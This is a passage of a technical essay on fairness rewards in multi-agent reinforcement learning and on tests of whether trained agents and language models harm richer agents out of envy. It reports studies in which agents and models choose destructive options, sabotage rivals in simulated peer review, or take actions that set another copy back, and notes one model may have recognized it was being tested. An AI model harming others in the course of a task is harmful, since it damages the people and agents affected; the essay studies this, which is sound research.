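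Their own experiments tested a 45° target among agents with equal abilities. They trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played together in each episode, with the same 1-for-50 fine as in the original games. In Harvest, populations with a 45° target earned an average total of 666 points, compared with 588 for individualistic populations (0°) and 1,553 for populations at 90°. The 45° populations had an equality score of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.29 for the 90° populations. In Cleanup, the 45° populations earned about 1 point in total. All of these agents earned the same for an apple, so the experiments don't show what happens when some agents earn more for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

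### Ten harvesters with unequal apples

*Fairness over Equality* tests that case in Harvest, with apples worth 0.5 to half the agents and 1.5 to the rest. Each agent sees an 11-by-11 area around itself, and the beam again removes its target for 25 steps in a 1,000-step episode. The agents use independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns on its own how much future reward to expect from each action and treats the others as part of its surroundings. Demir and colleagues compared selfish agents, inequity-averse agents (α = 3, β = 0.05) and agents with a 45° SVO target (w = 0.02), running each condition ten times.

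The selfish agents stripped the orchard, and the low-reward ones fired more often than the high-reward ones. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty for being behind.

The size of the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because standing still doesn't reduce it. By the formula, a low-reward agent should value an extra apple at about 7.5 points instead of 0.5, since each one narrows the gap with five richer agents for many steps. Perhaps the agents never learned this. Most of a low-reward agent's penalty depends on what five other agents eat, which may obscure the small effect of its own actions. In that case, the envy term left half the group unable to learn, rather than protecting the orchard or leading to attacks on the rich.

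Under SVO, both types fired about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward ones because this narrowed the reward gap. If they are right, this is the clearest case in which a fairness reward led agents to attack others that had done nothing wrong.

The SVO term gives low-reward agents an incentive to fire at others, especially at high-reward agents. If everyone eats at the same rate, a low-reward agent's angle is about 65°, so it gains when the others' average reward falls. Removing a high-reward agent lowers that average three times as much as removing a low-reward one. High-reward agents have an angle of about 32°, so they gain nothing from the SVO term by firing.

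However, the evidence for targeting is indirect. Demir and colleagues counted how many hits each type made and how long each type was out of the game, but not who hit whom. If both types fired equally often and hit others at random, they would spend equal time out of the game, so something made the high-reward agents more likely to be hit. Other agents may have aimed at them, or they may have spent more time near the apples, where they were more exposed to everyone's beam, including each other's. Demir and colleagues use location to explain a similar gap under inequity aversion, where the low-reward agents were away from the apples and so escaped being hit.

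The size of the gap is also unclear, because the paper plots it as a curve without giving a number. For a type with five agents, a difference of 0.1 on the peace measure would correspond to four extra hits per episode. The strength of the motive again depends on whether the angle is in radians or degrees. For a low-reward agent that eats one apple every ten steps, and so earns 0.05 points per step, the SVO penalty would be about 0.007 per step in radians or 0.39 in degrees. Targeting is much more plausible if the angle is in degrees, and a designer can check the unit in the released code.

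Not every hit was leveling down, either. Removing an agent leaves more apples for the rest, so even a selfish agent can gain by firing, and the selfish agents did fire. Under SVO, the high-reward agents fired as often as the others, although the SVO term gave them no reason to. Some of the low-reward agents' hits were presumably also aimed at getting more apples.

### Two agents and their coins

The second game, Coins, has two agents and coins in two colors, one for each agent. An agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. Agents cooperate by collecting only their own color. In the unequal version, the high-reward agent earns 1.5 points per coin and loses 3 when the other agent takes a coin of its color. The low-reward agent earns 0.5 and loses 1.

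Selfish agents took every coin they could and ended with average returns of zero, which follows from the payoffs. If half the coins each agent takes belong to the other, the high-reward agent earns 1.5 for each coin it takes and loses 3 for every two coins the other takes, so its gains and losses cancel. The same is true of the low-reward agent.

Inequity aversion led to some cooperation, but Demir and colleagues report that it worked poorly for the high-reward agent in particular. Their weights in this game, α = 0.05 for envy and β = 0.1 for guilt, suggest that guilt rather than envy is the reason. With smoothing, the guilt penalty cancels up to 85% of the value of each coin that a leading agent collects. The high-reward agent leads even when both agents cooperate perfectly, so it has little incentive to collect its own coins.

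### Rescaling to each agent's own range

Demir and colleagues propose three changes to both fairness rewards. The most important is to compare how well each agent is doing relative to its own range of outcomes, instead of comparing raw rewards. They illustrate this with two prisoners, A and B. B has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The payoffs below are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with A's listed first.

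| A | B | Original payoffs | Rescaled payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
| Defects | Defects | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Prisoner A's payoffs run from −3 to 0 and prisoner B's from −8 to −5. Rescaling subtracts each prisoner's worst payoff and divides by the width of that prisoner's range, which is 3 for both. When both cooperate, A's rescaled payoff is (−1 + 3)/3 and B's is (−6 + 8)/3, so both get 0.67. The original payoffs are misleading because B gets less than A in every outcome, even when B betrays A.

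The rescaling affects only the envy and guilt terms of the Fehr–Schmidt formula, so each prisoner still cares about its actual sentence. The table shows how much a prisoner gains under this formula by defecting instead of cooperating.

| | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| B, original payoffs | 1 + 3α | 1 + 3α |
| A, original payoffs | 1 − 3β | 1 − 3β |
| Either prisoner, rescaled | 1 − β | 1 + α |

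With the original payoffs, envy increases B's incentive to defect whatever A does. After rescaling, envy encourages defection only against a defector, and guilt discourages defection against a cooperator. In this game, rescaling makes the reward respond to conduct, which comparing raw totals cannot do when one player starts behind.

Rescaling also shrinks the gaps, here to a third of their size. Before rescaling, guilt keeps A from exploiting a cooperating B whenever β is above 1/3, but afterwards β must be above 1. A designer who rescales therefore has to choose the weights again.

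In training, nobody gives the agents a table of possible outcomes. Each agent's smoothed reward e is instead rescaled to the range it has covered so far:

ê = (e − lowest e so far)/(highest e so far − lowest e so far).

Demir and colleagues report that these ranges settle quickly during training and clearly reflect the difference between high-reward and low-reward agents. But a range can be stable without showing what an agent could achieve. Suppose A and B have equal abilities, but A eats an apple at every step and keeps B away from the trees, so B gets only one every ten steps. A's rescaled reward approaches 1. B's highest smoothed reward is only about 1.5, so its rescaled reward averages 0.63. B gets a tenth as many apples as A, yet the rescaled gap is only moderate, because the formula rescales B's reward using only what B got while A was blocking it. Both B's envy and A's guilt are then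 much too small for the real difference in treatment.

Fines distort the range in another way. Suppose A's smoothed reward has varied between 0 and 6, and a fine then takes it down to −45, widening the range to 51 points. Once the fine has faded, A's rescaled reward is about 0.88 even if A earns nothing, so A looks well off and may attract more envy than before. The Harvest game in *Fairness over Equality* has no fines, but Coins has penalties of up to 3 points, which could produce a milder version of this error.

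Even with a perfect range, agents could still satisfy the reward by harming others. Rescaling changes which agents count as ahead, but an agent that is behind on the new scale still gains when the leader loses. In Harvest, a leader's rescaled reward decays almost to zero while the leader is out of the game.

### Agent-specific weights and local estimates

The second change multiplies each agent's social weights by a number φ, so that agents with more influence on the environment face stricter demands. Demir and colleagues chose the values of φ by hand for each game. For inequity aversion in Harvest, φ is 4 for low-reward agents and 6 for high-reward agents.

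The multiplier φ applies to envy as well as guilt. In Harvest, it raises a high-reward agent's guilt weight β from 0.05 to 0.3 and its envy weight from 3 to 18. Demir and colleagues also trained agents in a version of Harvest where everyone earns the same per apple but five agents have a wider beam and a φ of 6. The agents best able to harm others therefore have the strongest motive to do so whenever they fall behind on the rescaled measure. Multiplying only β would come closer to the stated aim.

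The chosen values don't always follow the stated principle either. In another version of Coins, one agent can take the other's coin to make only its own color appear for 25 steps. This agent has more influence than the standard agent, but its multiplier under inequity aversion is lower (8, compared with 13.5).

With the third change, agents no longer need to know every other agent's reward at all times. Each agent keeps an estimate of how each of the others is doing on the rescaled measure. It updates the estimate for another agent directly when that agent is in view. Otherwise, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see. In Harvest, the average age of these estimates soon fell to a low level.

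Local estimates may also reduce firing for a reason unrelated to fairness. If no agent can see a target while it is out of the game, the estimates of its reward stay at their old level for those 25 steps, so the shooter's envy doesn't fall until the target returns. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward in their version of Harvest, envious agents stopped policing the others effectively, and stale estimates could have a similar effect.

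### What the repaired rewards achieved

With all three changes, results improved in every unequal game that Demir and colleagues tried. In Harvest with unequal apples, both types kept harvesting under inequity aversion and fired less. Under SVO, the difference in time out of the game disappeared. In Coins with unequal rewards, both agents learned to collect only their own color under inequity aversion, faster than with the original reward. With unequal beams, the original inequity-averse reward had outperformed selfish learning but widened the difference between the two types. The repaired version removed that difference.

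These results support the three changes as a package. Demir and colleagues did not test them separately in training, so the results don't show how much rescaling contributed. Two details of the games narrow the possibilities:

- In Coins, each agent sees the whole grid, so local estimates can't explain the improvement there. It must come from rescaling, the new weights or both.
- In Harvest with unequal beams, the two types had similar reward ranges, so rescaling had no clear difference between them to correct. The improvement there may come from the weights, the local estimates or the smaller gaps that rescaling produces for everyone.

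The comparison also somewhat favored the repaired rewards, because they had an extra tunable weight for each type of agent. Demir and colleagues also searched for good weights for the original rewards, but they report checking those weights in the versions of the games where all agents were alike.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested unequal agents in Clean Up, where two of five agents received 2 points per apple and the others 1. In some groups, agents knew each other's true rewards. In the rest, each agent judged the others' apples by what they would be worth to itself, so it could not see the difference in value. Under inequity aversion, the poorest agent earned 117 points in groups where agents knew the true rewards and 224 in groups where they did not.

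However, the gap in value does not explain that difference. In every group, the high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and received about twice the return, so even agents that could see the gap did nothing to close it. Mohamed and colleagues had chosen the weights for agents with equal rewards, and they note that a real test would need a strong penalty for being ahead. It would also need a substantial envy weight to show whether the poorer agents would harm the richer ones.

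## Testing a trained agent for leveling down

An agent in Harvest may fire at a richer one to get its apples, to punish overharvesting, or to preempt an attack it expects. To test whether an agent levels down, a designer has to give it a choice in which only the payoff gap can explain the harm.

The designer can test the reward by training new agents on it in a small game, as Hughes and colleagues did when their envious agents learned to destroy a neighbor's apples. The designer can also test the trained agent itself by freezing its policy and putting it in an altered version of the environment it trained in. But a frozen policy responds only to what it observes. If the designer cuts the fine from 50 points to 5 and the agent sees no sign of the change, it will fire as often as before. The agent therefore needs to observe the size of the fine, and to have trained with fines of different sizes.

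### The procedure

In the steps below, B is the agent under test and A is the other agent.

1. Offer B an action that only destroys. It costs B c points, takes d points from A, and frees nothing that B could collect. This rules out harm for gain, which is always possible in Harvest. A second button should cost the same and do nothing. If B presses both equally often, it is pressing at random.
2. Assign the gap by lottery before either agent has acted. A has then done nothing wrong, so B cannot be punishing misconduct.
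3. Vary the damage ratio d/c and A's lead separately. An envious agent stops pressing when the ratio gets too low, while an agent with a fixed habit of attacking does not. An agent that only wants to finish first presses when the harm will put it ahead, but not when the harm would merely narrow the gap.
4. Remove any future interaction. B meets A once, and A has no button. This rules out deterrence, retaliation and striking first.
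5. Repeat the test with B level with A, and then with B ahead. At a positive price, an agent with nonnegative α and β never gains from harming someone who is level with it or behind it. If B still presses, it has a motive other than inequity aversion, such as spite or a taste for being ahead.

The fourth step can change the result completely. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people could pay to disable a partner and wipe out the partner's earnings. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players could do this and zero when only one could. In other one-sided games, 11% to 15.5% of people still destroyed something, so fear of attack explains much human destruction but not all of it.

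With smoothed rewards, the designer should remove future interaction by putting A out of reach after the choice and letting the episode continue. If the episode ended right after the choice, harming A would relieve B's envy for only one step, and B might hold back for that reason alone.

The test is more informative if B can choose to spend the same amount on raising its own payoff instead of lowering the leader's. An envious agent always values gaining a point more than taking one from the leader, so if B can gain six points or destroy six for the same amount and chooses to destroy, envy does not explain its choice.

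The other addition would help to explain why agents in Harvest fined each other. Agents in that game observe each other's smoothed rewards, so a designer can change the reward that B sees for A without changing A's behavior. B could then be shown a careful harvester with a high displayed reward and a careless one with a low displayed reward. B is responding to income if it fires mostly at the careful one, and to conduct if it fires mostly at the careless one.

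### Recovering α and β

Each weight has to be tested with its own set of choices, because α matters only when an agent is behind and β only when it is ahead. The table assumes two agents, payoffs compared as final totals, and a gap wide enough that no choice changes who is ahead.

| B's position | B can pay 1 point to | B starts doing so at | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | Take r points from A | r | α = 1/(r − 1) |
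| Ahead | Give A k points | k | β = 1/(k + 1) |
| Ahead | Take r points from A | r | β = −1/(r − 1) |

Suppose B, when behind, will give up 1 point to destroy 4 of A's points but not to destroy 3. Its α is then between 0.33 and 0.5. If B, when ahead, will give up 1 point to give A 3 points but not to give A 2, its β is between 0.25 and 0.33.

These ranges predict choices the designer has not yet used. Suppose B can give up 1 point to remove 11 from A, and A leads by less than 10, so the harm would put B ahead. By the overshoot formula, B should start pressing once A's lead is between 4.7 and 6.5 points. If B presses at a lead of 2, or refuses at a lead of 9, the Fehr–Schmidt formula does not describe B's behavior, however well the weights fitted the earlier choices.

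For an agent trained on smoothed rewards, these numbers describe its behavior, not the weight in its reward function. An agent that starts pressing at a ratio of 3 behaves as if α were 0.5. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a weight of about 0.06 in the reward is enough to produce this behavior, because each fine reduces envy for many steps.

Real choices are rarely consistent enough to give a single switching point, so researchers usually estimate the weights together with a noise parameter, which makes B likelier to press the more it would gain. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, but it uses one coefficient on the absolute size of the gap, which forces the envy and guilt weights to be equal. The estimate for an agent with α = 0.6 and β = −0.6 could then be near zero, as if the agent didn't care about inequality, even though it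 would give up some of its own payoff to harm the other agent at any ratio above 2.7, whether behind or ahead.

Ultimatum games are also a poor source for the weights, although *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them for language models much as Fehr and Schmidt did for people. A responder may refuse because the proposer was stingy, an explanation the lottery in step 2 would rule out, and a proposer may offer a generous share out of fear of refusal instead of guilt.

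### Metrics that hide the harm

Researchers usually judge groups of agents by a few summary measures, and some of these improve when agents level down. The table gives four invented outcomes for two harvesters, with the usual fine, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent imposing it. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. For two agents, the Gini coefficient is the difference between their payoffs divided by twice the sum.

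| Outcome | A's return | B's return | Apples eaten | Collective return, net of fines | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fires | 100 | 40 | 140 | 140 | 0.79 |
| B fires once and nothing else changes | 50 | 39 | 140 | 89 | 0.94 |
| B fires once, A holds back, and the orchard recovers | 60 | 99 | 210 | 159 | 0.88 |
| Both agents almost stop eating | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

In the second row, equality rises from 0.79 to 0.94 while the collective return falls by 51 points and nobody gains anything. Equality is highest in the two worst outcomes, and it is higher under pure destruction than in the case where the fine did some good. The measure also stops making sense once fines push the total return below zero. For returns of −50 and 10, the formula gives an equality of 1.75, even though perfect equality is 1.

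The number of apples eaten can also mislead, since it is 140 in both of the first two rows. The collective return is not enough by itself, because a fall could mean that agents are fining each other or that they have stripped the orchard. Reporting both figures separates these problems, since apples eaten measures how well the group managed the resource and the difference between the two figures measures what it lost to fines. The two figures can move in opposite directions. A group that eats 500 apples instead of 200, but fires eight successful shots, ends with 92 points instead of 200.

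This comparison fails if the beam removes its target from the game instead of fining it, because there are no fines to subtract. The designer then needs to count hits and the time each agent spends out of the game.

The most useful record is a log of every hit, with the shooter, the target, which of them was richer, and what the target had just been doing. The designer can then calculate the share of hits that fell on richer agents that had not overharvested, and compare it with the share that random firing would produce. The published Harvest results do not include this figure.

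### Applying the test to language models

Researchers can run the same test on a language model with a prompt that describes the payoffs and the lottery and asks it to pick an option. The harvesters were trained on their points, but a language model gets no reward for points in a prompt. Its choices instead show how it acts on payoffs described to it, and small changes in the description may affect those choices.

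In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. Chen, Hansen and Lu later summarized the results in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, putting GPT-4o's envy weight (α) at 0.18 and its guilt weight at 0.67, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people. Taken literally, an α of 0.18 means that GPT-4o would give up some of its own payoff to harm a richer player once the damage ratio exceeded 6.6. But its choices hardly responded to changes in the payoffs, so there is little reason to expect it to switch at that ratio or any other.

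Chen and colleagues recommend drawing payoffs and wording from a very large set, so that a model cannot recognize a famous game and play it "fairly". The designer can also multiply every payoff by ten. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this does not change the agent's choices, because it multiplies the gain and the loss from harming the other player by the same factor. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial models changed their behavior with the scale of the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, often in opposite directions. If a model's switching point moves with the scale, no single α fits its behavior.

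### neuralFOMO

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure envy in language models. It tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, in a points game. In each conversation, a model chose among four options that gave points to itself and to another model. A message then told it that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and it could change its choice. A second message told it which option the other model had supposedly picked, and it could change again. The 56 pairings and 16 combinations of messages made 896 conversations for each of three payoff tables.

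One of the tables is below, with the score that the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives to each option.

| Option | Own points | Other's points | Combined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7 | 12 | 5 − 2α |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 − 3β |
| Third | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 − 4β |
| Fourth | −1 | −6 | −7 | −1 − 5β |

Envy can explain choosing the second option over the first. The model gives up 1 point and the other player loses 6, so the model moves from 2 points behind to 3 ahead. This raises its score if 2α − 3β is greater than 1. With no guilt (β = 0), α must be above 0.5. At the average human weights of α = 0.467 and β = 0.331, the first option scores higher.

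Nonnegative weights can't explain a choice of the third or fourth option. The model is already ahead with the second, so choosing either of the others gives up its own points and adds to the guilt penalty. The third option becomes the best only if β is below −2, and the fourth only if β is below −3. Either choice therefore implies spite or a preference for winning by as much as possible, with each point the other player loses worth more than two-thirds of a point of the model's own.

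This reasoning applies cleanly only to the first choice in each conversation. After that, the model may believe that it trails in a running total, and it could remain behind no matter which option it picks. If so, envy alone favors the third option once α exceeds 2 and the fourth once α exceeds 3. A wish to finish first could have the same effect, since the model might need a larger swing to overtake its opponent. At the last message, retaliation is another possible motive, because the other model may just have made a hostile move. In one transcript, a Qwen model gave up 4 points to hurt its opponent after such a move, possibly in retaliation.

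Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Llama 4 Maverick as the most destructive of the models, since it moved toward options that imposed heavy losses on the other model even when this lowered its own payoff. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adapted to their opponent's choices, and Grok-3-mini mostly maximized its own points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the second option throughout, usually with an ethical justification. Mistral Small 3.2, which they call the most cooperative, also relied on the second option in at least one of the tables.

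The second option deserves more suspicion than they give it. In the table above, it cuts the combined payoff from 12 to 5, and it is the only harmful choice that ordinary envy explains. GPT-5-mini's explanation for making the same choice in another table was that the first option would leave it "worse off comparatively". If any model in the study was leveling down because of envy, the evidence is more likely to be in these mild-looking choices than in Llama's extreme ones.

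Several problems make the scores hard to interpret. The prompts describe a 100-point evaluation and state whether the model is leading or lagging, so a model that tries to win may be following the instructions. The labels also don't match the formulas. The "self-first" score is supposed to measure how much a model prioritizes its own points, but it rises as the model gives them up, and the option that gives the model the most points scores zero. So when Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that self-interest rose from one table to the next, their formula implies that models gave up more of their own points.

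The payoff tables have the same problem. In the "constant gap" table, the other model leads by 2 in the first option and trails by 2 in the rest. In the table analyzed above, the lead is supposed to grow with the model's own payoff, but it grows as that payoff falls.

They also gave the models four psychological questionnaires about envy. Some answers were openly hostile, but the researchers acknowledge that a model may report feelings it does not have. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the results are more useful for learning how to run such a test than for learning how current models behave.

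### Punishing unfair dictators

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested punishment by a bystander in *Outraged AI*. Using a bystander makes it easier to tell whether the punisher is responding to the divider's conduct or to unequal payoffs. One player divided 30 points with another, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer with 10 points could then give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's payoff to zero. The other player gained nothing from the punishment. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each played as 1,017 simulated people whose profiles matched those of 1,017 human participants.

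The models punished more often than people did, and their punishment depended less on its price. GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose. People punished more as the split became more unequal, but the models' punishment jumped when the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed high. Asking the models to report their emotions made them punish more.

The jump is hard to explain by envy. The observer is already 5 points behind the divider at the equal split of 15:15, and only 6 behind at 16:14. If punishment is free, removing the divider's lead relieves the observer of 2.5α points of envy at 15:15 and 3α at 16:14. An observer that punishes almost always at 16:14 because of envy should therefore punish often at 15:15 too.

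A wish for equality between the other two players doesn't explain the punishment either. At 16:14, it turns a gap of 2 points between them into a gap of 14. The models seem to have followed a rule of punishing any unfair split, however small the unfairness and however large the penalty. This rule is destructive, since it wipes out 16 points when the divider strays one point from an even split, but it depends on what the divider did. These models might not punish a player who was richer by luck. The experiment did not test this.

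### Tests from 2026

A few newer experiments include parts of the procedure, and in each, one could easily mistake some other behavior for envy. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes played a public-goods game in groups of four, where each player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. At three of the sizes, players who contributed more to the common pool received more punishment.

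Punishing the largest contributor harms the poorest player, because everyone gets the same return from the pool. In the example in Teo's prompt, the model has put in 10 tokens and the others 14, 8 and 11, so the four earn 27.2, 23.2, 29.2 and 26.2 respectively. An envious model would punish the member who put in 8, since the member who put in 14 already earns less than the model does. Retaliation doesn't explain the punishment of high contributors either, because receiving punishment in one round hardly predicted punishing in the next. Teo suggests that the models react to whoever contributed most conspicuously. The largest model did the opposite and punished low contributors.

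Some harmful choices may be mistakes. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports how often models in groups of five broke a promise in a way that lowered both their own payoff and the group's. The average over six games ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-V3.2, even though the games were symmetric and no player was assigned an advantage that others could envy. So if a model presses the destructive button 10% of the time, that is weak evidence of leveling down unless it presses the no-effect button much less often.

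A numerical agent with the same goal is another useful baseline. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) describes a simulation of peer review in which models, some of them in rings of allies, could sabotage rivals' papers. Ring members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 75% to 80% of their chances to sabotage outsiders, while reviewers outside the rings took 12% to 20%. The numerical agent showed no such difference, so the payoffs alone don't account for it. Loyalty to the ring is a likelier explanation than envy, since the difference depends on membership and not on who is ahead.

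*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) contains the experiment closest to the first steps of the procedure. Two copies of a model each had a task to finish on shared systems. One started behind and could take an action that would set the other back. The trailing copy took this action in 9 of 156 episodes, across three models, when its payoff depended only on its own result, and in 118 of 156 when its payoff depended on the difference between the two results.

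The second figure is mostly evidence that models pursue the goal they are given. A reward based on the difference rises when the other copy fails, so a model can have reason to cause that failure without being envious. The 9 episodes with independent rewards are better evidence of disposition, but the two copies also competed for limited capacity, so some of the harm may have been an attempt to get ahead with the task. Giving each copy its own capacity would remove this motive.

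These figures come from prompts that listed the harmful action among the options and stated its effect. When the prompt did not list the action, no model used it, although it was still available. A test that leaves the model to find the action may therefore show no harm, even if the model would do a great deal of harm when told about it.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never took the action in a combined 100 episodes, even where it would have benefited them. When they explained why, they mostly cited fairness or harm to the other participant. Kanchi cautions that Opus 5.5 may have recognized it was being tested. Each model also ran only 10 to 20 episodes per condition, and zero in 10 is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

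## Changing the reward so that harm no longer satisfies it

A designer can check the reward formula before training and choose one under which another agent's loss never counts as an improvement. Testing can also reveal leveling down, but only after the agent has been trained.

### The condition a safe reward must meet

If A's payoff falls while everyone else's, including B's, stays the same, B's reward must not rise. This must hold whichever agent A is and whoever was ahead at the start. An agent trained on such a reward may still have reasons to harm others, but their loss alone never increases its reward.

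With any positive envy weight α, an agent can raise its own reward by lowering the payoff of an agent ahead of it. When B is behind A in a group of N agents, each point that A loses adds α/(N − 1) to B's reward. Neither lowering α to a smaller positive value nor rescaling payoffs to each agent's own range removes this gain.

A reward with only the guilt term meets the condition. While B is behind, A's losses leave B's reward unchanged. Once B is ahead, each point A loses lowers B's reward by β/(N − 1). This holds for any nonnegative β. The upper limit on β is needed only to keep a leading agent from throwing away its own payoff.

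The condition rules out only harm that brings the agent nothing except the other's loss. A purely selfish agent meets it but will still steal apples or drive a rival away from a tree.

### Five outcomes under six rewards

Suppose again that B has 4 apples and A has 10. B can leave things as they are, destroy six of A's apples, take three of them, take eight of them, or give up one of its own so that A gets six more. The table gives B's reward for each outcome under six formulas:

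- Envy and guilt uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and guilt only uses β = 0.25.
- Positive weight puts 0.2 on A's payoff when A is better off than B and 0.4 when A is worse off, with the rest on B's own. These are social-welfare preferences in Charness and Rabin's sense.
- Maximin is the lower of the two payoffs.
- Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the payoffs.
- Generalized Gini sorts the payoffs and gives the lowest the largest weight, here 2/3 for the lower and 1/3 for the higher.

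| Reward | Leave (B 4, A 10) | Destroy six (4, 4) | Take three (7, 7) | Help A (3, 16) | Take eight (12, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy and guilt | 1 | 4 | 7 | −3.5 | 9.5 |
| Guilt only | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Positive weight | 5.2 | 4 | 7 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Maximin | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Nash welfare | 6.3 | 4 | 7 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Generalized Gini | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

Only the reward with envy rises when B destroys A's apples. Under the guilt-only and maximin rewards, B's reward stays at 4, so if pressing the button takes nothing from B, B has no reason to prefer either choice and may press at random. If pressing reduces B's own payoff at all, B does better by leaving the button alone. The other three rewards are safer because destruction lowers them even when pressing takes nothing from B.

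The formulas differ more in what they lead B to do instead. With guilt only or the positive weight, B gets the highest reward by taking eight of A's apples. The even split would give B a higher reward only if the weight on a worse-off agent exceeded one half. Maximin and Nash welfare are highest at the even split. Generalized Gini is highest when B gives up an apple to help A, even though A is already ahead, because the richer agent's gain of six apples outweighs the poorer agent's loss of one. Under maximin, B would refuse that exchange no matter how much A stood to gain.

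*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that requires a fair solution to be efficient (it wastes nothing), impartial (it treats identical agents alike) and equitable (it helps the worse-off). Efficiency is the requirement that rules out leveling down. If a welfare function rises whenever any agent's payoff rises, it falls whenever any agent's payoff falls, so destroying payoffs cannot increase it.

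A single formula covers several of these functions. It sums r^(1 − q)/(1 − q) over the agents' returns r, and Kim and Sycara use it to score trained agents. At q = 0 this is the total return, and as q grows it approaches maximin. At q = 1 a logarithm replaces the fraction, which gives Nash welfare. An extra point for an agent with return r adds r^(−q) to the score. At q = 1, a point for B, who has 4, therefore counts 2.5 times as much as a point for A, who has 10. A's points still add to the score at any finite q.

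Where fines can push payoffs below zero, Nash welfare can reward harm unless it is adjusted. If both agents are 4 points in debt, the product of their payoffs is 16. Fining A 50 points raises the product to 4 × 54 = 216, so the unadjusted geometric mean rises too. Wei and colleagues avoid this with a reward based on a weighted average, with an exponent that controls the concern for equality. They average gains and losses separately and subtract the average loss from the average gain, so a larger loss for anyone always lowers the reward. However, among agents in debt, this formula favors concentrating the losses on one of them. With equal weights and an exponent of 0.6, two agents that each lose 2 points score −2, but they score about −1.3 if one loses 4 and the other loses nothing.

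### Training on welfare instead of comparison

Agents may learn very little from a reward even when harming others doesn't satisfy it. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents on maximin as one of their baselines. In one game, ten agents chased ghosts and grew larger and faster with each ghost they caught. Agents that moved at random caught 84 ghosts in total, selfish agents 791, and maximin agents only 18. The worst agent's catch was nearly always close to zero whatever any other agent did, so the maximin agents had almost nothing to learn from. In a second game, where four agents took turns on one resource, maximin agents used it 47% of the time and selfish agents 96%.

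Giving every agent the group's average reward has a related weakness, since each agent gets the same reward whoever does the work. Wei and colleagues tried this with pairs in Cleanup. In all ten runs, one agent cleaned while the other only ate, and the pairs earned 0.18 points per step. With their own reward, which puts 0.7 of the weight on the other agent and also counts equality, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, and the pairs earned 0.31. Their reward also uses expected future returns instead of smoothed past ones, so an agent isn't penalized for having just eaten.

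In Harvest, concern for the other agent seems to matter more than concern for equality. Wei and colleagues found that pairs stopped exhausting the apples once the weight on the other agent was high enough. In groups of five, strengthening the concern for equality made no significant difference until they set it to an extreme value, and even then the apples ran down.

Kim and Sycara change how the agents learn from their rewards, but not the rewards themselves. At each update, an agent calculates one change to its policy that would raise its own return and another that would raise the group's average. If the two changes are compatible, it follows a weighted mix. If they conflict, it improves whichever return is lower and removes any part of the change that would reduce the other. An agent that is behind therefore works on its own return without lowering the average. Destroying a leader's payoff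 would lower the average without raising the agent's own return.

In the paper's Cleanup game, where some agents started nearer the apples than others, this method produced a Gini coefficient of 0.22, compared with 0.54 for inequity-averse agents. In Harvest the two were almost equally fair, but the inequity-averse agents earned much less. These games are a fair test of sharing, but they gave agents no beam to harm each other with, so they don't test whether agents would hold back from using one.

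### Replacements that keep the flaw

Some rewards have no separate envy term and still pay for destruction. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent purely on equality, with the reward

1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff).

The equality agent's own payoff affects its reward only through the comparison with others' payoffs, so any equal outcome earns the maximum reward of 1. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, but the equality agent's reward is 1 in both cases.

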